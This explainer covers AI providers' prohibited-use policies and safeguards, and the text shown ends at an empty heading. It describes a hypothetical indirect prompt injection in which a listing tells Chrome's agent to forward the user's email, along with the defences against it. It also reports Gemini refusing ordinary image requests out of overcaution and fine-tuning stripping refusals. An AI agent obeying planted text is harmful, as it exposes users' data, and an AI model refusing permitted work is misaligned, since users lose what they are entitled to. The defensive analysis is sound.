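# Prohibited-use policies and safeguards for generative AI products

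## What a prohibited-use policy is and where safeguards act

Generative AI products, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. The same product can draft a wedding speech or a fraudulent letter from a bank, and its provider (the company that offers the product or its underlying model) cannot foresee everything people will ask for. Providers therefore publish a prohibited-use policy, a set of binding rules on what people may not do with their AI products. They back the rules with safeguards, which are technical or human measures that prevent, detect or limit prohibited use. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* are three current examples. Other companies use the name "acceptable use policy".

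The rules cover both people who chat with a product directly and developers, the businesses and individuals who build applications on a provider's model. Developers usually connect to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) traces these policies to older rules for websites, school networks and library computers. Library rules for 3D printers are among the closest parallels, because the printers can also make a wide range of objects. Some public libraries forbid patrons to print untraceable guns or swastikas.

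### Legal force

A prohibited-use policy binds users because it is part of the terms of service, a contract that also covers fees, minimum age and liability. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describes its terms as "a contract between you and Anthropic" and makes the usage policy part of them. A business that accepts OpenAI's *Business Terms* also accepts OpenAI's usage policies. When a company releases a model for anyone to download, the rules are often in the licence that comes with the files.

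Many providers also write rules for how the model, rather than the user, should behave. Klyman notes that many companies train their models to answer politely, but a user who coaxes out a rude reply has broken no rule. Frameworks for catastrophic risk, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, apply to the company itself. In them, a company commits to which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what protections it will have in place before it releases a model that has them.

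It is uncertain how far courts will enforce the contract with the user. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, find that most American courts will hold people to a website's terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them. The federal appeals court for the western states enforces terms that a user had to click to accept, but not terms merely posted on the site. Ownership is a harder problem, because Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably protects neither a model's outputs nor its weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), and some courts will not let a contract forbid copying what copyright leaves free. The contract also binds only the people who accepted it, so it does not cover a stranger who finds an AI-made picture online and reposts it.

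When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no company that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use rules, even where the misuse was plain. In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a user, accusing them of breaching its terms by generating child sexual abuse material. This was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over its own system's output, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI wants damages, a permanent injunction against the user's access to Grok and a declaration of breach. xAI said in the same complaint that it had taken down 52,222 accounts so far that year, which suggests how rare lawsuits are compared with the usual penalty of account removal.

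The usual penalty is loss of access. Account enforcement means warnings, limits, suspensions and bans that apply to a user or customer rather than to a single message. Anthropic reserves the right to use any of these, and to slow an account down. Google warns on its help page for the policy that it may respond to repeated violations by restricting a person's use of its generative AI products or their Google account, and it offers an appeal. Restrictions on the account could hurt someone who keeps years of email and photographs there far more than losing a chatbot would.

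### The usual contents

These policies consist mostly of bans. Some ban content regardless of the user's purpose, such as sexual material involving children and non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images of a real person, whether real or generated, that are made or shared without that person's consent). Others ban activities, such as breaking into computer systems or running a scam, where the words or code may look harmless but the purpose violates the policy. Google, for example, bans impersonation "in order to deceive." Providers also protect themselves by banning users from evading their safeguards or using a model's outputs to train a rival model.

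Companies usually set conditions on high-risk uses. All three require some form of human review or supervision when AI helps make important decisions about a person, in fields such as employment, housing or insurance. Anthropic also requires that a qualified person be able to watch and stop machines its model controls, such as vehicles or presses.

Disclosure duties are a smaller part of these policies. Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to make clear that they are AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. Exceptions vary considerably between companies. Google may make them for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI grants them to individual partners, for one approved use at a time.

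### The 2024 survey

Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, made the first detailed comparison of these policies, using texts current to April 2024. The comparison covered 30 organisations that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI products run. Of the 30, 19 had their headquarters in the United States and 12 openly released the weights of their main model. For each organisation, Klyman looked for binding restrictions in the terms of service, then in the main model's licence, then in any separate document that either mentioned.

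Klyman read every policy line by line and listed each distinct prohibited use, which produced 127 categories. Klyman then checked every policy against the list, counting a category only if the policy included it in nearly identical language. Anthropic's policy included 69 of the 127 categories, OpenAI's and Cohere's included 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi included 6.

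Misinformation and harassment were the most common prohibitions, each in 26 of the 30 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Only nine policies named political content, eight medical advice, seven weapons and four eating disorders. More policies named misinformation than child abuse, which Klyman interprets as a sign that some companies respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be so, but the method does not rule out another explanation. All 30 policies ban illegal content in general terms, so a drafter who relied on that clause would have had less need to name child abuse material than misinformation, much of which is legal.

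A 0 for weapons, for example, means only that the policy did not name weapons, and a general ban on illegal use may still have covered many cases. Policies for open models averaged 24.5 prohibited uses, against 20 for closed ones. One reason Klyman suggests is that developers lose nothing by writing a rule nobody can enforce. That is plausible, but with so few policies and such a wide spread within each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

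The differences between individual companies are more solid. Klyman measured how often two policies agreed, as the share of the 127 categories on which both had a 1 or both had a 0. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against each of the six other companies whose models Amazon's cloud service also distributed, so in each pairing the two texts differed on more than 50 categories. A cloud company that wanted to enforce every policy faithfully would have needed several sets of filters, and Klyman found little evidence that any had built them. (The measure counts shared silence as agreement, so very short policies look alike.)

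The companies surveyed disclosed little about enforcement. In an earlier blog post with the same title as the paper, Klyman cited a 2023 index in which 3 of 10 leading companies disclosed how they enforced their policies and 2 gave users any justification when they did so. By the time of the paper, 10 of 14 companies disclosed some general details about enforcement, and 8 disclosed whether users could appeal. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

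Those counts are now out of date. Google rewrote its policy in December 2024, though it wrote in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had added no new policies and had not changed enforcement. OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, on 12 November. Some gaps have closed. Both of these companies now forbid promoting eating disorders, which neither named in 2024. Google has also published an outline of how it enforces its rules, which covers automated detection, human review, notices and appeals, but not how many violations the process catches.

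### One request, from training to the finished picture

Suppose a developer has used a provider's image model to build an app for making party invitations. A user types a request for a realistic news photograph of the local mayor in handcuffs. The mayor has not been arrested, and the user plans to post the picture the week before an election.

The earliest safeguards act during training, before any request is made. A provider can filter the data from which the model learns, as Stability AI does when it removes unsafe content from the training data of its image models. Filtering works best when the model would need to see examples of a prohibited kind of image to produce it. It does little to prevent an image of the mayor being arrested, because a model that has learned what arrests look like and what the mayor looks like can combine the two. The provider can also train the model further,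 often on people's ratings of its answers, until it tends to refuse certain requests. Refusals learned this way are easy to remove. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of further training, through OpenAI's own customisation service, removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT.

The system instructions come next. They are text that the provider or the developer places ahead of the user's message, and the model reads them with every request. The developer of the invitation app might write there that the app never depicts real people. Such an instruction takes little effort to write, and the developer can change it in minutes. But it is only text, and a model may fail to follow it if the user's message contains strong enough pressure to do the opposite.

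A separate check, usually a classifier, can screen the prompt before the model answers. A classifier is a model that labels a prompt or an output as likely or unlikely to break a given rule. Classifiers miss some violations and flag some permitted uses. If 100 of 10,000 requests break a rule, and a classifier flags 120 requests of which 80 are real violations, its recall (the share of violations it catches) is 80 percent. Its precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) is 67 percent. The other 40 flags are false positives, permitted uses that the safeguard wrongly flags or blocks.

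If the prompt passes, perhaps because the user described the mayor without giving a name, another check can examine the finished image before the user sees it. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) describes protections on both what the user enters and what the model returns. The second check has more information because it examines the actual image, but by then the provider has already paid to produce it.

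Account enforcement is based on patterns across many requests. One picture of a mayor in handcuffs might be a joke, but forty such pictures, each of a different town's mayor, look like a campaign. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company automatically scans traffic from developers who use its Gemini models and adds manual checks when a project keeps showing suspicious activity.

The last safeguard is a provenance mark attached to the picture, either a watermark or metadata that identifies it as made or edited with AI. Google's SynthID places an invisible watermark in the image. Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition that includes Google, attach tamper-resistant metadata about a file's creation and edits. These marks don't stop the user from posting the picture. They help a newspaper or social network that checks for them, but not a voter who sees the picture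 in a group chat and never checks.

All of this applies only when the request passes through the provider's computers. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer faces only the safeguards the provider built into the model, and can remove those with further training.

Providers choose and test these safeguards before release. Some conduct an end-to-end design review, which covers every stage from design through release to later monitoring. This review commonly includes red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the product produce prohibited results. A provider may then choose a staged release, opening the product to a few users, countries or languages first and widening access after checks. After release, providers carry out trend identification, searching usage data, investigations, user reports and outside sources for new or growing kinds of misuse.

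### Rules without safeguards, and safeguards without rules

A policy can include a rule that no safeguard enforces at any of these points. Henderson and Lemley found that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice, although their providers' terms restricted that use. Often, whether a use breaks the rules depends on facts outside the conversation. A fraudulent email, for example, can have exactly the same wording as an honest one. OpenAI forbids developers to offer tools that give others tailored professional advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but a model drafting such advice cannot detect whether a lawyer will read it before the client does.

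Other gaps exist because companies put less effort into building safeguards for some rules. Klyman points out that companies are less likely to train refusals for restrictions that few competitors share, and that data for building filters for those restrictions is also scarce. Closer monitoring would also mean looking at more private conversations. A rule without a filter still gives the company grounds to act once it learns of a violation. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, citing its usage policies.

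Safeguards can also block work that a policy permits. Anthropic warns users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. Its rules allow a security researcher to look for weaknesses in a system with the owner's permission, but the request may read exactly like an attacker's, and a classifier given only the text cannot check the permission. Anthropic therefore offers verified access, which loosens safeguards for approved professionals whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Researchers in computer security and the life sciences can apply, but until Anthropic approves them, its safeguards may continue to block their permitted work.

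## Google: a prohibited-use policy and the review of each product launch

Google's one-page prohibited-use policy applies to the Gemini chatbot, the Gemini API and any other Google product that refers to it. Its rules fall into four groups. The group on dangerous or illegal activities covers child sexual abuse, violent extremism, non-consensual intimate imagery, self-harm, instructions for making or obtaining illegal goods, violations of privacy or intellectual property, and tracking people without their consent. It also includes the rule on human supervision of important automated decisions. The security group covers spam, phishing, malware, attacks on anyone's infrastructure and attempts to get around Google's safety filters. Another group covers hate speech, harassment, incitement to violence and sexually explicit content, and the last covers fraud, impersonation and misinformation.

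Four of the five misinformation rules apply only to someone who acts "in order to deceive", and the fifth bans fraud. A user who passes off a fake photograph of the mayor in handcuffs as news breaks the rule on misleading claims about democratic processes, but a satirist who labels the same picture as a joke probably breaks none of them. The rules on harmful content apply regardless of the user's purpose. Read literally, the ban on "the insulting of others" covers a rude limerick for a friend's birthday, though Google probably doesn't want to enforce it that way.

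The exceptions are loosely worded too. Google described them as covering "certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic use cases" when it announced the current text, but the policy uses "documentary" and "scientific" instead of "journalistic" and "academic". A reporter who needs an exception would have to argue that the work is documentary or rely on the clause about substantial benefits to the public. The policy contains no procedure for requesting an exception. It also does not limit exceptions to certain rules, although criminal law would leave Google almost no room to grant one for child abuse material.

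### The 2023 original and the 2024 rewrite

Google published the original policy in March 2023, with three groups of bans instead of four. Much of the December 2024 rewrite only moved or shortened rules. The table lists the substantive changes.

| Subject | March 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions in fields such as employment or housing | Ban, with no mention of human supervision | Ban where no human supervises and the decision materially harms someone's rights |
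| Non-consensual intimate imagery | No rule by that name | Ban by name |
| Unfair effects on people, especially over protected characteristics | Ban | No rule by that name |
| Misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices | No separate rule | Ban if the aim is to deceive |
| Presenting AI output as human work | Ban on deceptively claiming that a human made it | Ban on deceptively claiming that a human alone made it |
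| Exceptions | Sexual content for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes falls outside the ban | Google may make an exception to any rule |

Google's statement that the rewrite added no new policies is fair for most of the page, but the rule on automated decisions became looser. A bank that used Gemini to reject loan applications under staff supervision would have had trouble reconciling this with the 2023 wording, but would have much less trouble now. The old rule's original scope is unclear because Google listed it under misinformation, where it fit poorly. Google also removed the rule on unfair effects. The policy still forbids hate speech and anything illegal, but it no longer has a rule written for problems such as a brochure in which every cleaner belongs to one ethnic group.

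The exceptions became broader but less certain. In 2023 the ban by definition did not cover an artist making an explicit image. Google may now make an exception for that artist, and also for a user whose work concerns violence or extremism, but it is not obliged to. Google also gave phishing and malware as examples of conduct that the new text explicitly rules out, although the old text had already named both.

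The wording seems to have stayed the same since. ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* lists no changes, and its latest copy of the policy, captured on 21 October 2026, was still dated 17 December 2024.

Google's general terms of service, which also cover its other products, are more specific about attacks on a model. Google forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" except within its own safety and bug testing programmes. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards, and prompt injection means planting instructions in material that the model will read. Varghese reported in *New Google update* that the terms that took effect for users in the United Arab Emirates on 30 July 2026 ban both practices, as well as the use of Google's AI output to develop machine learning models. An independent researcher who probes Gemini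 for weaknesses outside Google's programmes therefore breaks the terms, even if they report everything they find.

### Detection, penalties and appeals

When Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email, and any notice of a restriction includes a link to appeal. Google's examples of suspicious behaviour include attempts, such as trying to generate intimate images of someone without their consent, so a user can be reviewed even if the model refused every request.

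Enforcement against developers has more stages. Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days to detect violations. If an automated system flags something, an authorised employee may read it and confirm or correct the label. Google states that it does not train models on material logged for this purpose. Google may then email the developer to ask what the application is for. This is sensible because legitimate products can produce alarming traffic. A company that moderates a dating site, for instance, might send Gemini many abusive messages for sorting. If Google is not satisfied, it may limit the developer's access, suspend it temporarily or, for serious violations, close it permanently. These measures apply to all of the developer's access, so an app could stop working for every customer because of what a few of them typed.

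Google says that when people break its prohibited-use policies in Gemini or its coding agent, Antigravity, its standard approach is to warn them first and then disable only that service. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reported this statement after a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of a disabled Google account on 28 November 2026. The account had been disabled while Noah was trying to verify it for Antigravity, and many developers took this as proof that they could lose their email over a dispute about an AI tool. Sharma reported that Google restored the account within a day and said its anti-hijacking systems had made a mistake unrelated to AI use.

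Google's written rules leave it more freedom than that. The help page for the policy still allows restrictions on the Google account, and the API page allows Google, as a last resort, to close access to "other Google services". Google rewrote Antigravity's terms within days. A suspension now affects only Antigravity, not the wider account, and users can appeal it, according to Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*. Those terms cover only that coding tool. Gemini users have a public statement about Google's normal practice, which is weaker than a term in a contract.

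The incident was a false positive from a system unrelated to the prohibited-use policy, but it is relevant to appeals. Sharma points out that Noah had a post seen by millions and a reply from someone at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, while most people with disabled accounts have only the appeal form. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reported that Google was working to reduce such errors and would let more people recover accounts by text message. Neither the help page nor the API page has figures on how many appeals succeed.

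### The launch review

Google tries to catch many problems before a product reaches the public. It has described this end-to-end design review in three reports: *End-to-end responsibility* (May 2024), the *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) and the *Progress Report* (2026). The 2024 report divides the work into four phases and the 2026 report into seven layers, but the tasks are much the same.

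Almost everything in this account of the review relies on Google's own statements. The Gemini app is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Google had outside firms such as Apollo Research assess its Gemini 3 model. But the certificate covers whether a company has a working management system, and the assessments covered a model, so neither would show how carefully Google reviewed a particular app.

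The review starts from a taxonomy of risks, which Google based on its researchers' work, including more than 300 papers on responsible AI, and on advice from outside experts. The taxonomy covers safety, privacy and security, and problems such as output whose origin nobody can establish. Each product team uses it to work out which risks matter for its launch.

Google's most detailed example of this stage is AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. The company asked more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or otherwise threaten biosecurity. The assessment compared AlphaFold 3 with resources scientists already had, such as the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats public information adds little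 risk. A council of senior Google staff then reviewed the result.

Google assesses the model and the application separately, since one model can pose different risks in different products. For the model, Google documents the likely benefits and harms of possible uses. It also has requirements for filtering the training data and documenting how the model was made. Before releasing Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google tested whether the model could spread copies of itself, help with hacking, harm children or persuade people too effectively. Its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of the catastrophic-risk frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI, sets thresholds of dangerous capability for the most advanced models. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in time for Gemini 3.

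The requirements for an application depend on what it does and who will use it. An application that generates video or audio must carry a provenance mark such as SynthID, and one open to minors may need parental controls. Google also runs an early risk assessment to identify applications with risks large or new enough to need specialised tests. If a team wrongly classes its product as routine at this stage, it will skip the tests most likely to reveal the mistake.

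#### Known and unknown risks

Evaluations mostly test for risks that Google already knows about. A tester runs a fixed set of prompts and checks how often the answers break a rule. Google tested Gemma, its family of downloadable models, by having people rate answers to prompts about child abuse, harassment, gore and hate speech, and by running academic tests for bias. It also measured how much the models had memorised of their training data, which could include personal information. Google reported that the results were "within acceptable thresholds" but did not state the thresholds in its report, so a reader can't judge how strict they were.

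Much of this testing is now automatic. Experts write a few examples, a model expands them into a large test set, and another model grades the answers. This lets Google run the same tests far more often than it could with human graders. If the grading model misapplies a rule in the same way each time, however, the scores will look consistent and people may not notice the error.

Red teaming is meant to find what the fixed tests miss. Google's AI Red Team imitates attackers who want to break into a system or steal data. A separate Content Adversarial Red Team tries to get products to generate prohibited or harmful content, using whatever approaches its members can think of. Google also takes part in public hacking events and pays outsiders who report serious flaws.

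The content team had completed over 150 exercises by February 2025, and Google counts over 350 in 2025 alone. The increase may mean that the team grew or became faster, or that Google had more products to test. The counts show little about safety because the reports do not define an exercise, which could be an afternoon spent on one image filter or several weeks on a browsing agent. They also don't show how many problems the testers found, how serious those were, or whether Google delayed any launch to fix them. It would be more useful to know what share of serious problems red teamers found before launch and what share users found afterwards.

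#### The decision to launch and the tests after it

The team then tries to fix the problems the tests found, using the safeguards described earlier, such as further training and output filters. It can apply a fix to the underlying model or to the application built on it. Google notes that the application's developer may have more control over its setting than the model's developer. For example, a ban on violent imagery makes sense in a homework helper but would severely limit a tool for horror screenwriters, so it belongs in the application.

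Senior reviewers with experience in responsible AI examine the test results and the fixes, then decide whether the product can launch. For models, this happens in a launch review forum at Google DeepMind. Google has many more applications than models, and it reviews applications through shared launch software, a central group of risk experts and, for some product areas, separate forums. The three reports have no figure for how often reviewers delay or reject a launch, so it is hard to know whether the review regularly stops products or mainly documents decisions that the product teams have already made.

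Google usually launches products in stages, first to its own staff, then to invited testers, then to a small share of users, with further stages by country and language. After release, it collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, examines usage logs and follows complaints on social media. It also repeats earlier tests, since an update that improves one behaviour can break another without anyone noticing. If a problem appears in one product, Google checks whether others have it, which is probably quite useful because dozens of its products share a few models.

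### One product through the review: the agent in Chrome

In early 2026 Google added an agent called auto browse to its Chrome browser. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps instead of only answering a question. The user might ask auto browse to compare flights or fill in a form, and it clicks and types on websites by itself.

The risk assessment for such a product has to start with different risks than one for a chatbot, because an agent with access to someone's accounts can spend their money rather than just produce bad text. Google's main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the pages that the agent visits. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* lists malicious sites and third-party content embedded in other pages among the possible sources.

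Suppose a user asks the agent to contact the landlords of five flats. One listing contains hidden instructions for any AI that reads it to open the user's email and forward recent messages to a stranger. Several protections could stop this.

A classifier checks every page the agent sees for text that looks like an injected instruction. If it misses this one, the agent may try to open the user's email. Google also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, using what it calls Agent Origin Sets (an origin is roughly the address of one website). Filling in contact forms on a property site doesn't obviously require email, so the agent should be unable to open it. The limit helps much less if the user asked the agent to email the landlords, because the mail site is then relevant.

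A second model, the User Alignment Critic, also checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, which it compares with the user's original goal. The design's main advantage is that the critic never reads the web page, so the hidden text can't influence it directly. But the critic also has less information as a result. If the user wanted to contact a landlord, the critic should easily veto forwarding private messages to a stranger. It might have more trouble catching a manipulated offer to pay the landlord a higher rent, depending on how much detail the metadata contains.

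Finally, the agent must ask the user for confirmation before it takes a sensitive action. Google's examples are payments and purchases, posts on social media and the use of saved passwords. This protection depends on the user reading each request, and someone who has already approved many harmless steps may well approve the next one without looking.

Google calls the problem an open challenge and says it aims to make attacks difficult and costly. To test the layers together, its security researchers write a varied set of attacks, then use language models to generate many variations. Google has also built a closed imitation of the web where it can run dangerous tests without exposing real sites. These methods are reasonable, but the 2026 report gives no figures on how often attacks still get through, so readers have only Google's word for how strong the combined defenses are.

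All of these safeguards protect the user, and they do very little against a user who wants to break the prohibited-use policy. If someone tells the agent to post forty fake reviews, the critic checks that each action serves that goal, the review site is relevant to the task, and the user will confirm every post. Preventing such misuse depends on the model refusing the request, or on Google spotting the pattern later and acting against the account.

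Google has widened access gradually. Auto browse was at first available only to subscribers to the two most expensive plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra. On 4 December 2026 Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). In July Google had already let another agent, Gemini Spark, use Chrome with the user's signed-in accounts and saved credentials. Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that sensitive actions still needed approval. This web automation began in the United States, while Spark itself went to subscribers in more than 160 additional countries. Starting with paying customers limits the number of users while Google looks for faults, but a company would also do this with an expensive feature for purely commercial reasons.

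### The February 2024 pause

The best-known failure of Google's safeguards occurred while users were following the rules. On 1 February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Users in most countries could make images, including images of people, for free in English. Within three weeks they were sharing plainly wrong results. Requests for German soldiers of 1943 produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced a similar mix of ethnicities. Gemini also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February Google paused all generation of images of people.

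The safeguards had a sensible purpose. Image models learn from pictures on the internet, and without correction they tend to reproduce the stereotypes there, for example by showing nearly every doctor as a white man. In a company blog post the day after the pause, Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president responsible for Gemini, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems such as violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. He added that Google had also wanted requests for football players to produce images of a range of people.

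Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting, so Gemini made inaccurate pictures. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

Google's review, as the company describes it, has an obvious gap that could have let this fault through. Tests for prohibited content would have found nothing, because a historically inaccurate image of a soldier breaks no content rule. Gemini would have scored very well on a test of whether it shows a variety of people. To catch the fault, someone had to test for too much variety, by requesting images of people whose appearance is a matter of record and checking that the model didn't change it. Red teamers might have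 thought of this, but they usually imitate people with bad intentions, and the users who found the problem were mostly typing ordinary requests. Senior reviewers could not easily have made up for the gap either, since they judge a launch largely on its test results. Raghavan did not explain in his post whether anyone had tried historical prompts before the launch, so it is impossible to tell whether Google missed the problem or saw it and underestimated it.

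Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff a few days later that the responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and stronger evaluations and red teaming. Some structural changes followed in April 2024, when Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people who build the models, and moved other teams into its central trust and safety department. By May it had also set up a new team to look for unexpected patterns in generative AI products. Google described both steps in its report that month without connecting them to the images. The report did not mention the pause, although Google presented it as including lessons from the first half of 2024. Moving reviewers closer to developers can help them find problems earlier, but it can also make it harder for them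 to object to a launch their colleagues want, a possibility the report did not discuss.

Google let users generate images of people again in August 2024, using a newer image model, Imagen 3. It said that it had improved its test sets and red teaming, and it continued to rule out photorealistic images of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. It released the August version first to paying subscribers who wrote in English, whereas the February version had gone to most of the world at once. Google was similarly gradual with Gemini 2.0, a model with a wider range of outputs, releasing it through invited testers and in a limited set of countries.

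## OpenAI: from approving each application to one policy for all products

Google's launch review covers its own products, but OpenAI began by reviewing other companies' products as well. Its first API, opened in June 2020, let outside developers build on its language model GPT-3, but OpenAI had to approve each application before it could go live. OpenAI has since dropped that requirement for nearly all applications and now relies mostly on monitoring. The changelog at the end of its usage policies, which goes back to February 2021, records most of the steps in this shift.

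### Approval before launch

In 2020 OpenAI said it was offering an API instead of a model that anyone could download partly because an API let it respond to misuse. Its reviewers asked how risky a proposed application was, who would use it, how the developer planned to deal with misuse and how open-ended it was. Open-endedness was a key factor because an application that writes any amount of text from any prompt is as useful to a spammer as to a novelist, while one that only shortens product descriptions is of little use to a spammer.

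Some early rules excluded whole types of product. In the first changelog entry, dated 26 February 2021, OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later it added detailed case-by-case requirements.

Developers applied through a form, and OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal. Applicants had to submit a short video of each feature, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. They also had to state who the users were, how much text users could enter and receive, and what safeguards the developers had added, such as filters or human review.

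In November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API, which tens of thousands of developers were already using (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed applications before they went live, and it prohibited nine kinds of content, including hate, spam and malware. It prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. The company intended to allow more as its filters improved, and the current policy has no general ban on sexual content for adults.

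OpenAI loosened the review in 2022. In June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements. From 25 October developers could launch as soon as they had submitted OpenAI's registration form, without waiting for an answer, if they followed its policies and sent end-user IDs (codes that distinguish one user of an application from another). On 9 November OpenAI replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. In a notice that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company predicted that this would prevent misuse more effectively while "reducing up-front friction for developers."

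### Why OpenAI gave up the review

An OpenAI spokesperson said in March 2023 that the company had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps" and that its monitoring had improved significantly, according to TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*. TechCrunch pointed out that automation would also let OpenAI take on more developers when it was under increasing pressure to make a profit.

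A high approval rate could mean that nearly all developers were harmless. It could also mean that reviewers couldn't recognise a harmful application from a form and a video, or that the review had discouraged the people OpenAI would have refused from applying.

Some evidence suggests that the reviewers were checking the wrong things. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 while the review was still in force. OpenAI had designed its rules mainly around risks it expected, such as political disinformation and malware, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people roleplaying racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs to prevent long misleading articles, but in a pilot study the caps had little effect on violations. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some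 misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

The number of applications was also a problem, though perhaps a smaller one at first. Reviewing 10,000 applications at half an hour each would take one person about two and a half years, work that a well-funded company could divide among a small team. But each new feature could mean another submission, and the number of developers was growing quickly. Then, three weeks after ending registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a very open-ended application, which would have made it awkward to keep treating open-endedness as a warning sign in other developers' products.

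Prior review still had some support in the industry. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, joint recommendations from the same year, listed application approval as one way to enforce usage rules.

Monitoring can catch misuse that an application form would not reveal, because people planning a cyberattack or covert influence campaign are unlikely to describe their plans to a reviewer. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes a mix of classifiers, human reviewers and account enforcement against repeated violations. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

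In 2020, OpenAI's reviewers asked every developer who the end users would be. When OpenAI stopped approving each application, it gave up the chance to ask honest but careless developers about their users before anything went wrong. In March 2026, the US consumer group PIRG tested how easily it could become a developer. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

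### From one policy to three lists and back

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on use cases and content into a single policy. The policy still had specific requirements for some types of application. Chatbots had to disclose that they were AI, and consumer products in medicine, finance and law had to carry a disclaimer about AI's limitations.

The next rewrite, in January 2024, divided the rules again. OpenAI had started to let people without programming skills build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that they could share in a store. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes three lists of prohibitions, one for all services and the others for particular services. The rules for the store, for example, barred GPTs meant to foster romantic companionship. A spokesperson quoted in EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*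 described the universal rules as principles that would be "both easy to remember and apply".

Users did not always follow the policy. Within two days of the GPT Store's launch, they had added hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots, according to *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. A reviewer could have spotted most of these from their titles.

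On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the separate lists with one set of rules for all its products. A single list is easier to learn and prevents users and developers from facing different bans for the same conduct. It is less suited to duties that make sense for only one kind of product, and it omits the 2023 rules on chatbot disclosure and disclaimers. OpenAI has moved some such duties into other documents, so developers still need to read more than the usage policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for instance, require developers who use its synthetic voices to disclose that the speech comes from AI.

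### The rules in force since 20 November 2026

The current policy has five groups of rules. The first, on protecting people, bans uses such as threats, weapons development, real-money gambling and attacks on computer systems. It also bans unsolicited safety testing, so independent researchers have much the same problem as under Google's terms. Another protects privacy, with several bans that resemble EU law, and a third protects people under 18. A fourth forbids manipulation and deception, and its bans include fraud, cheating in schoolwork and political campaigning. The campaigning ban could cover truthful campaign material, whereas Google's policy bans misleading claims about democratic processes. The last group limits the training of other models.

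#### Human review of high-stakes actions

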